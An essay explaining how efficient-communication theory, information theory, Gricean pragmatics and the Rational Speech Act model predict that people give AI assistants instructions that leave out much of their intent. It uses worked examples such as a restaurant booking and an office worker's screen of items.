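# What efficient-communication theory predicts about underspecified human instructions to AI

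## Instructions, intent and context

According to efficient-communication theory, a body of work in linguistics and cognitive science, pressure to convey meaning with little effort has shaped human language, so speakers leave out what their listeners can work out. Linguists developed the theory to explain how people talk to each other, but people have the same habits when they use ordinary language to instruct AI assistants. If the theory is right, assistants will regularly receive instructions that leave out part of what the user wants.

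Suppose a user types "Book a table for four on Friday." The request gives only a party size and a day, but the user also wants dinner at about half past seven, this coming Friday, in the town where they live. The price should be roughly what they paid last time, and the restaurant has to accommodate a guest with a peanut allergy. It isn't careless to leave all this out, since a partner or a long-serving secretary would get most of it right without being told.

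The *instruction* is the words a user gives an assistant to say what to do. The *intent* is what the user wants done, including unstated conditions the user would insist on, so both the day and the allergy are part of it. *Context* is everything other than the current instruction that bears on its meaning: earlier conversation, the situation, files, habits, general knowledge. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, give context the same scope. They add that context shapes what a speaker wants to convey as well as the choice of words. They also borrow Wittgenstein's example of a builder who shouts "Slab!" to his coworkers. On a building site, that one word is a complete instruction to bring him the stone slab.

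*Common ground* is the part of the context that both parties have and take each other to have. Stalnaker (2002) traces the expression to lectures by the philosopher Paul Grice. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) shows why the second half of the definition matters. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then separately sends Barney the same message. Both men know she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows, so it is not common ground between them. One message addressed to both would have made it so. Similarly, if an assistant reads about the allergy in the user's mail without telling them, the allergy is not common ground, because the user has no reason to count on the assistant knowing about it.

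Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, sorts common ground by its source. Personal common ground comes from experiences particular people have shared, above all their conversations. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community, such as dentists or speakers of English. Nearly any English speaker will understand that "a table" means one in a restaurant, so that knowledge is communal, while knowledge of the allergy is personal.

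### Ambiguous, underspecified, implied, undecided

When people complain that an instruction was unclear, they may have any of several problems in mind.

A word or sentence is *ambiguous* if it has more than one meaning when read without context. Grammatically, "Call the guest with the new phone" can mean either calling the guest who owns a new phone or using the new phone to make the call.

An instruction is *underspecified* if it leaves open a difference that matters to the user. "Book a table for four on Friday" leaves the hour open even without a double meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a speaker who has sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto and mentions visiting "one of my sisters". The phrase has one clear meaning but does not specify the city. In another example from the entry, an order of filet mignon does not specify whether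 the meat should be cooked or raw. The place where the order is made supplies that condition, so a diner who received the meat raw would protest that this was not what they meant, while a butcher's customer would be content.

An *implied* meaning is something a speaker means by saying something else. For example, an assistant suggests the restaurant from last month, and the user replies, "We could hardly hear each other in there." The user is stating a fact about noise to ask the assistant to look elsewhere. The stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* is Barb, who answers "I have to work" when asked whether she is going to Paul's party. Recognizing her answer as a refusal takes *pragmatic inference*, which is working out what a speaker means from what they said, what they could have said instead, and the context. Further information can correct such inferences.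 If Barb had added that she might be able to leave early, she would not have implied a refusal. Grice's term, implicature, strictly covers only cases where someone says that something is the case. Commands that convey more than their words fall outside his definition, although they resemble implicatures in many ways.

Finally, the user's preference may be *not yet formed*. Perhaps they have never considered whether to sit indoors or on the terrace, and will only find out which they prefer when someone asks. An AI cannot infer from the words or the context a preference that does not exist yet.

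Researchers use "ambiguity" and "underspecification" in conflicting ways. In everyday English, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people often call something ambiguous simply because it lacks detail. Some researchers treat ambiguity as a special case of underspecification. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (2024) argues that every ambiguous sentence is also underspecified, since information from outside the sentence would settle the reading. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on incomplete tasks, likewise counts "missing" and "ambiguous" conditions as two forms of underspecification. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, instead list underspecification as one of two types of ambiguity and define it as the absence of critical information that the agent needs to do the task. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs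 Know What to Ask and When?*, treat the two as separate. They call a request ambiguous when it is uncertain which problem the user means to pose, and underspecified when the problem is clear but facts needed to solve it are missing. In an older technical sense, found in *Semantic Ambiguity and Perceived Ambiguity*, the underspecified thing is a representation in the listener's mind that leaves some readings unresolved.

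The difference in terminology matters because a success rate on "ambiguous" requests in one benchmark may concern what another benchmark calls underspecified ones. It is clearest to call words and sentences "ambiguous" and instructions "underspecified". An instruction can then be ambiguously worded without being underspecified, and vice versa. For example, "Call the guest with the new phone" can mean using the new phone to make the call or calling the guest who has it. If only one guest is coming, and the only phone around is that guest's new one, both readings may lead to the same action, and the ambiguity is harmless.

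An underspecified instruction is not necessarily a bad one. Pu and colleagues made their test by deleting information from complete tasks, and they classed tasks as "benign" when agents reliably inferred what was missing. Their everyday examples are more troublesome. "Book a reasonable flight" leaves out the budget, and "Send the report to the team" doesn't specify which team or whether to use email or chat.

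### Measuring what an instruction leaves open

Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, can measure how much an instruction leaves open. Suppose a user goes to only two restaurants, one Italian and one Thai, equally often. An assistant that knows this gives each restaurant a probability of one half before it reads the user's instruction. The probabilities it gives to possible intents at that point are its *prior*.

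*Entropy* is a measure, in bits, of how uncertain someone is among possible meanings. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. To compute it, take the logarithm (to base 2) of one over each option's probability, and average the results, weighting each by that same probability:

H(M) = Σ p(m) · log₂ (1 / p(m))

M is the intended meaning. With two equally likely options, each logarithm is 1, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the user chose the Italian place nine times in ten, the entropy would fall to about 0.47 bits (0.9 × 0.15 plus 0.1 × 3.32). If they always chose it, the entropy would be zero.

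*Conditional entropy* is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after learning something else. Here, U stands for the user's words and C for the context. "Book a table for four on Friday" fits both restaurants equally well, so reading it does not reduce the uncertainty about the restaurant, and H(M | U) is 1 bit. In this example, half of the dinners are with the user's children and half are with colleagues. The user picks Italian nine times in ten with the children and Thai nine times in ten with colleagues, but types the same words either way. If the assistant also has information about who is coming, the remaining uncertainty H(M | U, C) is 0.47 bits.

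The drop of 0.53 bits is the *mutual information* between the intent and the context, given the words. Mutual information is the average number of bits that learning one thing reveals about another. Cheng and Cotterell build their analysis on the resulting identity:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

In the example, the words alone leave an uncertainty of 1. Of this, 0.47 remains even for someone who also has the context, and context resolves the other 0.53. Cheng and Cotterell assume that the part that remains is generally small in natural language, because people typically understand each other. If so, context resolves most of what the words leave unclear.

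These quantities are averages, so although extra context cannot raise uncertainty on average, a particular fact can. An assistant that is fairly sure of Thai because colleagues are coming will be less sure on hearing that the children are coming too. Bits also measure uncertainty without regard to the stakes, so a bit of doubt about Thai or Italian counts the same as a bit of doubt about whether a guest can safely eat peanuts. Deciding whether a doubt is worth resolving requires a different quantity, the *value of information*, which is the expected gain in the outcome from learning something before acting.

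### The argument in four premises

An *efficient code* expresses meanings in signals that are understood at the least average cost. Gibson, Futrell and colleagues say in *How Efficiency Shapes Human Language* that researchers typically measure this cost by message length. Levshina, in *Communicative Efficiency*, speaks more broadly of minimizing the ratio of cost to benefit. A message can be very short when context has already narrowed the possibilities. Paul Revere's lanterns only had to distinguish between two possibilities for the British landing, so a one-bit message, one light or two in the Old North Church, could replace a whole sentence.

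The central argument then runs as follows.

1. An efficient code omits what context supplies.
2. Human language use comes close to such a code.
3. The code works only if speaker and listener share the context.
4. An assistant often lacks context that the user relies on.

Therefore, part of the intent must reach the assistant some other way than through the instruction.

Premise 1 is a mathematical claim with a published proof. Gibson and colleagues illustrate it with legal contracts and programming languages, which are tediously long because they try to leave nothing to context. They also note that information theory applies whatever the messages are about, to commands as well as statements. The premise is therefore not limited to descriptions of the world.

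Premise 2 is empirical and hard to test. The argument needs evidence about what one user types on one occasion, but much of the evidence that Gibson and colleagues review concerns whole languages, such as which words are short, how kinship terms divide up relatives, and how far apart related words stand in a sentence. To show that an utterance was the most efficient one available, a researcher would have to compare it with everything else the speaker might have said, and Gibson and colleagues concede that no general method exists for generating those alternatives. Efficiency predicts that people leave out what the listener can recover from context and keep the rest. Short instructions alone are not enough to establish the premise, since a merely lazy user would write them too.

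The lanterns also illustrate premise 3. A stranger in Boston who knew nothing of the arrangement would have seen two lights and learned nothing about the British. Cheng and Cotterell's model assumes shared context, though they acknowledge that this assumption often fails in practice. Between people, the failure usually takes little effort to repair. Clark quotes a real exchange in which Roger asks Nina whether she and her husband have a car. The repair takes two very short turns, in which Nina checks the phrase ("Have a car?") and Roger confirms it. She then answers no.

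Premise 4 concerns particular assistants at a particular time, and it is the premise most likely to change. Huang (2025), in *Who won the last elections?*, asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available language model, "When did we become a unified country?" The model answered as if "we" meant the United States. Compatriots can ask each other this question without naming the country, but the model's answer was useless to a user from anywhere else. Clark argues that chatbots can build little personal common ground because they have no biography, and little communal common ground because they belong to no community beyond "English speakers". On this account, a nuclear physicist will wonder whether a chatbot can follow talk of leptons. The claim about communal common ground is the weaker one, since a model trained on physics texts may well have the knowledge, even if the physicist isn't confident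 that it does. The claim about personal common ground is stronger, but it depends on the product. Huang mentions that some assistants can use the date, the user's approximate location and memories of earlier chats, and one with access to the user's mail might find the peanut allergy there.

If the premises hold, interpreting the words better will not close the gap. Cheng and Cotterell prove that the uncertainty H(M | U) limits how often any system can recover the intended meaning from the words alone, however much text it has learned from. In the restaurant example, an assistant with only the request can choose correctly at most half the time. If it also knows who is coming, it can be right nine times in ten.

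The argument depends heavily on the phrase "relies on" in premise 4. An efficient speaker who knows that the listener lacks some context will state it or check first, as Clark's tourist does when he asks a stranger "Are you from around here?" before asking the way to the British Museum. The theory therefore predicts short instructions to a friend but longer ones to a newcomer. The conclusion follows only if users overestimate what the assistant knows or find the extra typing not worth the trouble. Even then, the premises don't establish how much the instructions leave out, which could be the time of a dinner or nearly everything that matters about it.

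## Why an efficient language leaves out what context supplies

George Kingsley Zipf, an American linguist, argued in 1949 that speakers and listeners want opposite things from a language. Speakers would have the least work if a single word expressed every meaning. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, imagine that the word is "ba". A speaker who finds the accordion box too small says "ba", and so does one who expects rain next Wednesday. Neither has to search for a word, but their listeners have to guess what they mean. Listeners would have the least work if every meaning had its own word. Zipf thought real languages settle between these extremes, with some ambiguity.

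He also predicted from this balance that a word's number of meanings would grow with the square root of its frequency, so a word used a hundred times as often as another would have ten times as many meanings. His counts from a dictionary came close to that.

The linguist Thomas Wasow, writing with Perfors and Beaver in 2005, pointed out that total ambiguity wouldn't minimize effort even for speakers who care only about their own. Listeners would constantly misunderstand someone who said only "ba", and that person would then have to do extra work to explain. Similarly, a user who types three words and then spends ten minutes correcting the result hasn't saved effort.

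Piantadosi and colleagues accept the objection. They keep Zipf's idea of a trade-off, but describe it as one between clarity and ease rather than between two people who want opposite things. A signal is clear if a listener can very probably work out its meaning, and easy if it takes little effort to produce, transmit and process. Clarity and ease conflict because easy signals are scarce. Pilots say "Alpha, Bravo, Charlie" instead of "A, B, C" because the longer words can still be understood over a bad radio connection. Pronouns favor ease instead: "she" could refer to almost any woman, but it is very short, and listeners usually know who is under discussion.

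In 2002, Noam Chomsky cited ambiguity as a reason to doubt that language is well designed for communication. Piantadosi and colleagues reply that a well-designed language *would* be ambiguous, provided that context gives listeners some information about what speakers mean. They offer two arguments, one about information and one about effort.

### Information that context already supplies

Before anyone has spoken, a listener's uncertainty about the meaning is H(M), or H(M | C) on average if the listener knows the context. As long as context is at all informative about meaning, knowing it lowers the uncertainty:

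H(M | C) < H(M)

Speakers therefore need to supply only H(M | C) bits to make themselves understood in context. Anything more would repeat what the listener already has, so an efficient code leaves it out. A reader who lacks the context starts with H(M) bits of uncertainty but receives only H(M | C) bits from the same words. Shannon proved in 1948 that removing H(M) bits of uncertainty takes at least H(M) bits of information, unless one accepts some errors. So the reader cannot be sure what the speaker meant, and the words look ambiguous.

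Suppose an office worker has 16 items on a screen, including an invitation from the landlord, a supplier's invoice and a draft contract. The worker opens them one at a time, all equally often, and tells an assistant to accept, decline or postpone the open item, or forward it to a colleague. The four actions are equally likely for every item. That makes 64 equally likely intents, or log₂ 64 = 6 bits of uncertainty.

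The context is the item that is open. Each of the 16 contexts allows four intents, none of which occurs in any other context. An assistant that can see the open item has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty left, so context has supplied 4 of the 6 bits. The worker can supply the other 2 by saying "Accept", "Decline", "Postpone" or "Forward", and the same four words work in every context.

| What the assistant has | Intents still possible | Uncertainty |
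|---|---|---|
| Neither word nor context | 64 | 6 bits |
| Only the context (the open item) | 4 | 2 bits |
| Only the word | 16 | 4 bits |
| Both | 1 | 0 bits |

The worker would need 64 different signals instead of four to write instructions that make sense without the screen. If the worker had only the same four words, each instruction would have to be three words long (4 × 4 × 4 = 64) instead of one.

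Whether a short instruction works depends on which bits the worker leaves out. Suppose the worker types "the invitation from my landlord" instead of "Decline". That picks out one item of 16, which is worth 4 bits, but the assistant can already see the invitation and still lacks the 2 bits it needs. The instruction is useless even though it is longer. Piantadosi and colleagues make the general point that a language is ambiguous without being efficient if it omits something other than what context supplies.

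"Ambiguous" has a broad sense here, since M can be any set of meanings, from the senses of one word to the structure of a whole sentence. The instruction "Decline" has the same dictionary meaning whichever item is open, but it lacks an object. The argument covers instructions that leave something out, as well as words with several meanings, so it applies to what users type.

The proof assumes that speaker and listener have the same code, or nearly the same, and are equally good at using context, but it assumes nothing about grammar or about how likely the various meanings and contexts are. In the example, the assistant must see what the worker sees, and both must take a bare verb to apply to the open item. An assistant that can't see the screen has one chance in 16 of picking the right item. Piantadosi and colleagues mention work by Juba, Kalai, Khanna and Sudan (2011) that relaxes the shared-code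 condition somewhat, since ambiguity can still shorten messages when two people's expectations differ by a limited amount.

The calculation also ignores the effort of inferring meaning from the words and their context, since it counts only the bits in the words. It doesn't allow for noise either. Over a bad line, "Bravo" repeats information that "B" already carried, but the repetition helps the listener identify the letter.

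Finally, an efficient language will look ambiguous out of context, but a badly designed one might too, so ambiguity alone doesn't show that a language is efficient. Piantadosi and colleagues admit that they don't see how to test the argument on real languages, because it predicts only that ambiguity exists.

### Using the easy words more than once

The argument from effort makes a testable prediction. Some pairs of meanings hardly ever come up in the same situations, such as a run in baseball and a run in a pair of tights. An unambiguous language would have a different word for each, and one word would be easier than the other, perhaps because it was shorter or more familiar. If speakers used the easier word for both, one meaning would take less effort to express and the other would take the same effort as before. Context would keep the two apart, so nobody would be confused. A single pair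 like this is enough to show that an unambiguous language could be made easier.

In the office, the worker might at first say "accept" for invitations and "countersign" for contracts. Nobody mistakes a contract they have open for an invitation, so the worker can say "accept" for both, which makes the instruction for each contract one syllable shorter.

This depends on listeners being able to tell the meanings apart with little effort. If they had to stop and puzzle each time, the effort would outweigh the saved syllable. Piantadosi and colleagues think listeners can do it easily enough. People work out much subtler things than word meanings all the time in conversation, and many experiments have found that they use context quickly as they listen or read. Outright confusion is a more serious problem. Wasow, Perfors and Beaver had collected real cases of it but could not estimate how often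 it happens, and Piantadosi and colleagues treat it as rare enough to ignore, at least as an approximation.

If languages do work this way, the easiest words should have the most meanings.

### Slow speech and cheap inference

How heavily speakers should rely on context depends on how much time and effort talking takes compared with inference. Levinson (2024), in *The Dark Matter of Pragmatics*, argues that talking takes much more. People can produce at most seven or eight syllables a second. Speaking uses over a hundred muscles, and the speaker also has to decide what to say, find the words and fit them into a sentence. Finding a single word takes well over half a second before any sound comes out.

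Levinson converts the top speed of speech into about 96 bits a second for English. Measurements across many languages put the actual rate at about 39, while a typical broadband connection carries 30 million or more. People easily understand a recording of fast speech at three times its original speed, and probably at four times the fastest anyone can talk. Speaking therefore limits how fast people can communicate, and speakers get around this limit by meaning more than they say. Piantadosi and colleagues quote Levinson's earlier formula from 2000, "inference is cheap, articulation expensive". On this view, speakers should leave as much as they can for the listener to infer.

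As Levinson stresses, these bits measure the coded signal, not the amount of meaning it conveys. The difference is large in the office example. Measured by entropy, context saves the worker 4 bits, or a tenth of a second at 39 bits a second. But English wasn't designed for telling 16 items apart, so to name the item aloud, the worker would have to say something like "the invitation from my landlord". Those nine syllables would take more than a second even at top speed, so the real saving is over ten times the entropy estimate.

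"Cheap" here refers to the effort of inferring, not the consequences of inferring wrongly. Levinson's book opens with the crash of Avianca Flight 052 in 1990. The crew repeatedly told New York controllers that they needed priority and were running out of fuel, but never used the word "emergency". The controllers took its absence to mean that the situation wasn't critical, an inference that required almost no effort but was wrong. The plane crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. An assistant that guesses which invoice to pay runs a similar, though far less deadly, risk, because it can guess with almost no effort but paying the wrong invoice may be costly.

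Levinson's figures describe spoken interaction and do not transfer directly to typing, but some of the reasoning does. Most people type more slowly than they talk, and they still have to decide what to say and find the words. A language model can process a page in the time its user needs to type a sentence. The gap between slow production and fast comprehension is, if anything, wider than in conversation.

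But typists can get around the bottleneck in ways that speakers can't. Nobody is waiting for them to finish, so they can reread the instruction and add a line. They can also supply some context with almost no effort, by pasting in a long contract or writing down a preference once for the assistant to reread on every task. The bottleneck remains for whatever the user would have to compose afresh, such as an explanation that the landlord takes offense easily and needs a polite refusal.

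Typing also rules out gestures, which Levinson describes as one of the ways people get around the limit on how fast they can speak. Someone can say "He went that way" and point, or say "The boss says redo it" while rolling their eyes. In a typed instruction, the user has to put the direction or the attitude into words, or the reader won't get it. A user who types the way they talk may leave out those words even though no gesture replaces them.

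Writers do compress. In *Ambiguity Avoidance is Overrated*, Wasow points to signs and newspaper headlines, which are very short and often read with little context. "Wet Floor", for example, could be a warning or an order. Wasow offers this only as anecdotal support, and signs have less space than a chat window. Levinson's argument gives good reason to expect short typed instructions when users would have to compose anything longer, but much less reason to expect them to leave out a file they could attach.

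### Do easy words have more meanings?

The second premise of the central argument was that human language use comes close to an efficient code. Vocabularies are convenient for a first test of this premise because databases list words and their meanings.

Piantadosi and colleagues measured the ease of a word by its number of syllables, how often people use it, and its *phonotactic probability*, which is how common its sequences of sounds are in the language. In English, "sand" has a high phonotactic probability and "sphinx" has a low one. The researchers then used regression to estimate the effect of each measure while holding the others constant.

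They began with homophones, words that sound the same but differ in meaning, such as "we" and "wee". From CELEX, a database of English, German and Dutch, they took about 65,000 English sound forms, 311,000 German ones and 278,000 Dutch ones, and counted how many words shared each form. Short forms and frequent forms had more homophones in all three languages. Forms with more probable sounds had more homophones in German and Dutch. English showed a slight effect in the opposite direction, but it was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

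One objection to the link with frequency is that a word with more meanings has more uses, so it will turn up more often whether or not people find it easy. Piantadosi and colleagues answer that a word with three meanings should then be about three times as frequent as a word with one, but frequency rises much faster than this. Their reply is reasonable, but it shows only that something besides the number of uses affects frequency.

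They then studied related senses of one word, such as "runs" in "a person runs to the store" and "a train runs between Boston and New York." Among about 25,000 English nouns, verbs and adjectives, shorter, more common and more typical-sounding words had more senses, and the pattern held within each part of speech.

For the last test, they counted how many words each syllable appears in. A syllable that appears in many words leaves the listener unsure which word is coming, so it is ambiguous in the broad sense of the entropy argument. The theory predicts that shorter syllables will appear in more words. English and Dutch fit this prediction, but in German, longer syllables appeared in more words once frequency was held constant. A further check found an effect of length independent of frequency only in English.

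The evidence for the prediction was good for words but weaker for syllables, and it came from three closely related languages. Piantadosi and colleagues thought it was hard to explain why ambiguity appeared in these particular places without a pressure for efficiency.

### What chance would produce

Trott and Bergen, in *Why do human languages have homophones?*, gave an answer in 2020. Short, typical-sounding words would collect homophones by accident.

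There are far fewer possible short words than long ones. A language with 1,000 syllables has room for 1,000 one-syllable words but a million two-syllable words. Real vocabularies don't grow nearly that fast. The English list that Trott and Bergen used has 7,706 words of one syllable, 15,247 of two and 11,379 of three. A larger share of the short forms is therefore taken, so a new short word chosen at random is more likely to match an existing word than a new long one is. Rules about which sounds can go together make the crowding worse, because they push new words toward the same common sequences.

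To see how many homophones this would produce, Trott and Bergen built ten artificial vocabularies each for English, German, Dutch, French and Japanese. They fitted a statistical model to the sound sequences of each language's real words, then used it to generate new words until each artificial vocabulary had as many words of each length as the real language. The procedure neither favored nor discouraged homophones.

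The artificial vocabularies gave single forms far more meanings. The most overloaded form in real English has 7 homophones, compared with 17 to 28 in the artificial versions. In Dutch, it has 5, compared with 72 to 116. The average number of homophones per form was also higher in the artificial vocabularies, except in Japanese, where the difference wasn't significant. In all five languages, homophones were more concentrated among short and typical-sounding forms in the artificial vocabularies than in the real ones. So the pattern that Piantadosi and colleagues found doesn't require any pressure to reuse easy words, and there may even be pressure against overloading them.

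However, in English, French and Japanese, a larger share of real forms had at least one homophone than in the artificial vocabularies (15.6 percent against 14.3 percent in English). Trott and Bergen suggest that languages allow homophones but limit how many meanings share the same form.

In *On Homophony and Rényi Entropy*, Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2021) explain why the Dutch numbers look suspicious. They found that the kind of model Trott and Bergen had used did well on the words it was fitted to but badly on words it had not seen, which means it had partly memorized the vocabulary. Such a model will generate the memorized words repeatedly, and every repetition counts as a homophone. The artificial vocabularies would then contain too many homophones, and the real ones would seem to have few by comparison.

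Pimentel and colleagues repeated the comparison with a neural network that predicted unseen words much better. They measured the chance that two words picked at random from the vocabulary sound the same. In English, about one pair in 33,000 matches (15.02 bits), compared with one in 28,000 under the model (14.77 bits), so English has fewer homophones than chance predicts. Dutch has more, with one pair in 25,000 against an expected one in 37,000. For German the difference wasn't significant. They concluded that there was no clear pressure for or against homophones. They also warned against basing strong claims on these figures, since even the better model overfits a little and the results changed somewhat when they included words made up of several parts.

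Trott and Bergen (2022), in *Languages are efficient, but for whom?*, then asked more narrowly whether *frequent* words have more or fewer homophones than expected. This time they kept the real words and redistributed their meanings, dividing all the meanings of words of a given length among the forms in proportion to how probable each form's sounds are. For example, the form shared by "steak" and "stake" would get about 6.9 of the 7,706 one-syllable meanings, or 5.9 homophones, but it actually has two.

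In all six languages Trott and Bergen studied (the earlier five plus Mandarin), frequent forms had fewer homophones than this baseline predicts. Frequent words still have more meanings than rare ones, as Zipf observed, but the difference is smaller than it would be if only sound and length mattered. In English, the shortfall grew by about half a homophone with each tenfold increase in frequency. Trott and Bergen take this as a sign that languages limit the effort required of listeners. When a common word has an extra meaning, listeners have to work out many times a day which meaning is intended.

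This result is compatible with the one from Pimentel and colleagues. The baseline distributes the same number of meanings as the real language, so it has the same total number of homophones and can differ only in how they are distributed. Trott and Bergen also found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with a neural network, so the criticism of their earlier model doesn't account for the pattern.

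A more serious doubt is whether the baseline is neutral between speakers and listeners. It gives the most meanings to the forms with the most probable sounds, so it is neutral only if such forms help both equally. Trott and Bergen cite studies showing that both benefit, and say they know of no evidence that either benefits more. They accept that their interpretation would be in serious trouble if one did.

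*Word Forms Reflect Trade-Offs Between Speaker Effort and Robust Listener Recognition* (Meylan and Griffiths, 2024) gives some reason to think it is wrong. Words with probable sounds are easier to say, but they also resemble many other words, so a listener has more candidates to rule out. Meylan and Griffiths modeled how a listener would identify each of the 10,000 most frequent English words from its sounds, and calculated how strongly other words competed with it. Words with more probable sounds tended to face stronger competition, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect.

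Meylan and Griffiths tuned three of the model's settings to maximize the correlation, though it was at least 0.68 with every combination they tried. Their calculation covers only English and describes an idealized listener, not real ones. They were addressing a different proposal, by Mahowald and colleagues in 2018, that typical-sounding words are easier for everyone. But if Meylan and Griffiths are right, Trott and Bergen's baseline already favors speakers. Real languages could then be easier for listeners than the baseline and still favor speakers overall.

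The same idea may help with a puzzle that Wasow raises. English adds meanings to existing short words even though it has plenty of easy syllables that it has never used, such as "gub", "rit" and "plig". Meylan and Griffiths mention similar gaps ("dob", "fiss", "lub") as a sign that something limits how much a language can use easy forms. A new word "gub" would be easy to say but also easy to mishear as "gum", "cub" or "tub". That would make such syllables less useful than they look, although nobody has shown that this is why English leaves them unused.

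### From vocabularies to requests

Given the dispute, the evidence from homophones no longer supports the claim that languages reuse easy words because they are easy. Whether any remaining pressure is for or against homophones depends on a disputed baseline.

Homophones are only a small part of ambiguity, however. Trott and Bergen cite estimates that 7 to 15 percent of English word forms have homophones, while up to 80 percent have several related senses. Their 2022 analysis leaves out related senses. They think languages might even favor words with related senses, because people learn and process them more easily. Piantadosi and colleagues' finding about word senses has therefore not been tested in the same way, and chance might explain it too.

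The entropy argument doesn't depend on homophones. "Decline" would leave out the landlord's invitation even in a language that had none. The argument requires that context is informative, that the two sides share a code and that inference takes little enough effort. The homophone studies bear at most on the last condition. If common words have fewer meanings than chance would give them, working out the right meaning takes effort that adds up over many conversations, and speakers should leave somewhat less to inference than Levinson's slogan suggests. Even so, Trott and Bergen regard a language that reduces listeners' effort as efficient. They agree with Zipf that a language balances the effort of speakers and listeners, but disagree about where that balance lies.

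The bigger limitation is that facts about whole languages don't show what one user omits from a request. Vocabularies develop over centuries without anyone planning them. "Knight" and "night" came to sound alike because English lost a sound, and "sheik" and "chic" because it borrowed one word from Arabic and the other from French. Trott and Bergen sketch how individual choices might produce changes in a vocabulary. A listener sometimes misunderstands a word with too many meanings, the speaker rephrases, and over many conversations people come to prefer a clearer alternative. A user who has just started with a new assistant hasn't had time to adjust in this way.

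Some evidence is closer to what people do on a particular occasion. Pimentel and colleagues report that they found, in earlier work from 2020, that speakers make the surrounding context more informative when a word is ambiguous. An efficient speaker should do this, because the context then supplies information that the word lacks.

However, speakers sometimes leave out information that context doesn't supply. In an experiment by Ferreira, Slevc and Rogers (2005), as Wasow describes it, one person had to describe a picture so that a partner could pick it out from several. When the pictures included a large and a small bat (the animal), speakers added a word such as "big" or "small" 99 percent of the time. When they included an animal bat and a baseball bat, speakers added a clarifying word only about 60 percent of the time. The rest of the time they just said "bat", whereas an efficient speaker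 would have added the word, because nothing in the context could have told the partner which one they meant.

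## How speakers choose what to leave out and listeners work it out

Most accounts of how speakers decide what to put into a sentence go back to Paul Grice. He argued in 1975 that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate, and he sorted these expectations into four groups of maxims: say what is true (quality), say what is relevant (relation), say it clearly (manner), and say the right amount (quantity). The quantity maxims are that a contribution should be as informative as the conversation requires, and no more.

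Because of these expectations, listeners infer more than an utterance literally says. Rohde and Kurumada (2018), in *Alternatives and Inferences in the Communication of Meaning*, give an example in which Sam asks Nick how many kids he has, and Nick says "two." That would be true even if Nick had three, since a father of three does have two. Sam still concludes that Nick has exactly two, because if he had three, "three" would have been as easy to say and more informative.

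In 1984 the linguist Laurence Horn reduced most of the maxims to two conflicting principles. Under his Q principle, speakers should say as much as they can, and under his R principle, no more than they must. They apply Zipf's conflict between listeners and speakers to a single utterance. They also lead listeners to interpret omissions in opposite ways. Under the Q principle, what Nick didn't claim is probably false, so he presumably has no third child. Under the R principle, what a speaker didn't mention is probably as usual, so someone who says "I broke a finger" presumably broke their own.

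An assistant needs both of Horn's principles to understand "Book a table for four on Friday." It can infer that no fifth guest is coming because the user didn't say five, and that the user probably wants dinner even though the request doesn't mention it. The principles don't include a way to calculate which inference the listener should choose when they conflict, or how sure the listener should be.

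### The Rational Speech Act model

In 2012 the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed such a calculation, the *Rational Speech Act* (RSA) model. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes it as three layers of reasoning, each built on the one before.

The bottom layer is an imaginary *literal listener*, who knows what words mean but never wonders why the speaker chose them:

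L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) · ⟦u⟧(s)

Here s is something the speaker might mean, u is the utterance, and P(s) is the listener's prior. The term ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if u is true of s and 0 otherwise. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The right-hand side is calculated for every possible s, and each result is divided by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the basic model, the literal listener has a flat prior, which treats all possibilities as equally likely.

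Next comes a *speaker* who weighs how well the literal listener would understand each utterance against what the utterance costs:

S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α · [ln L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

The cost C(u) might depend on the utterance's length or on how rare its words are. The number α measures how strongly the speaker favors the best utterance. At α = 0 the speaker picks utterances at random, and as α grows the speaker picks the best one more consistently.

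The top layer is a *pragmatic listener*, who works backwards from the utterance by asking how likely the speaker would have been to say it for each possible meaning:

L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S₁(u | s)

Frank and Goodman applied the model to a small game. Three objects are in view: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind and may say one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". If the speaker says "blue", the literal listener rules out the green square and gives the other two objects a probability of 0.5 each.

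With α = 1 and no costs, the speaker chooses each word in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would assign to the right object after hearing it. For the blue circle, that probability is 0.5 for "blue" and 1 for "circle", so the speaker says "circle" twice as often as "blue". For the blue square, it is 0.5 for both "blue" and "square", so the speaker uses them equally often.

| Object the speaker means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
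|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" compares how likely a speaker would be to say it for the square (1/2) and for the circle (1/3). If both objects were equally likely beforehand, the square now has a probability of 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6. The square is more likely because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

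The strength of the listener's inference depends on α. If α is 4 instead of 1, a speaker who means the circle says "blue" only once in 17 times, so the listener's probability for the square rises to about 0.89.

The listener's inference also depends on cost, because a word the speaker didn't use is informative only if the speaker could easily have used it. Suppose "circle" has a cost of ln 2, or about 0.69, which makes the speaker indifferent between saying it and halving the chance of being understood. A speaker who means the circle is then equally likely to say "blue" or "circle", and the pragmatic listener's probability returns to 0.5.

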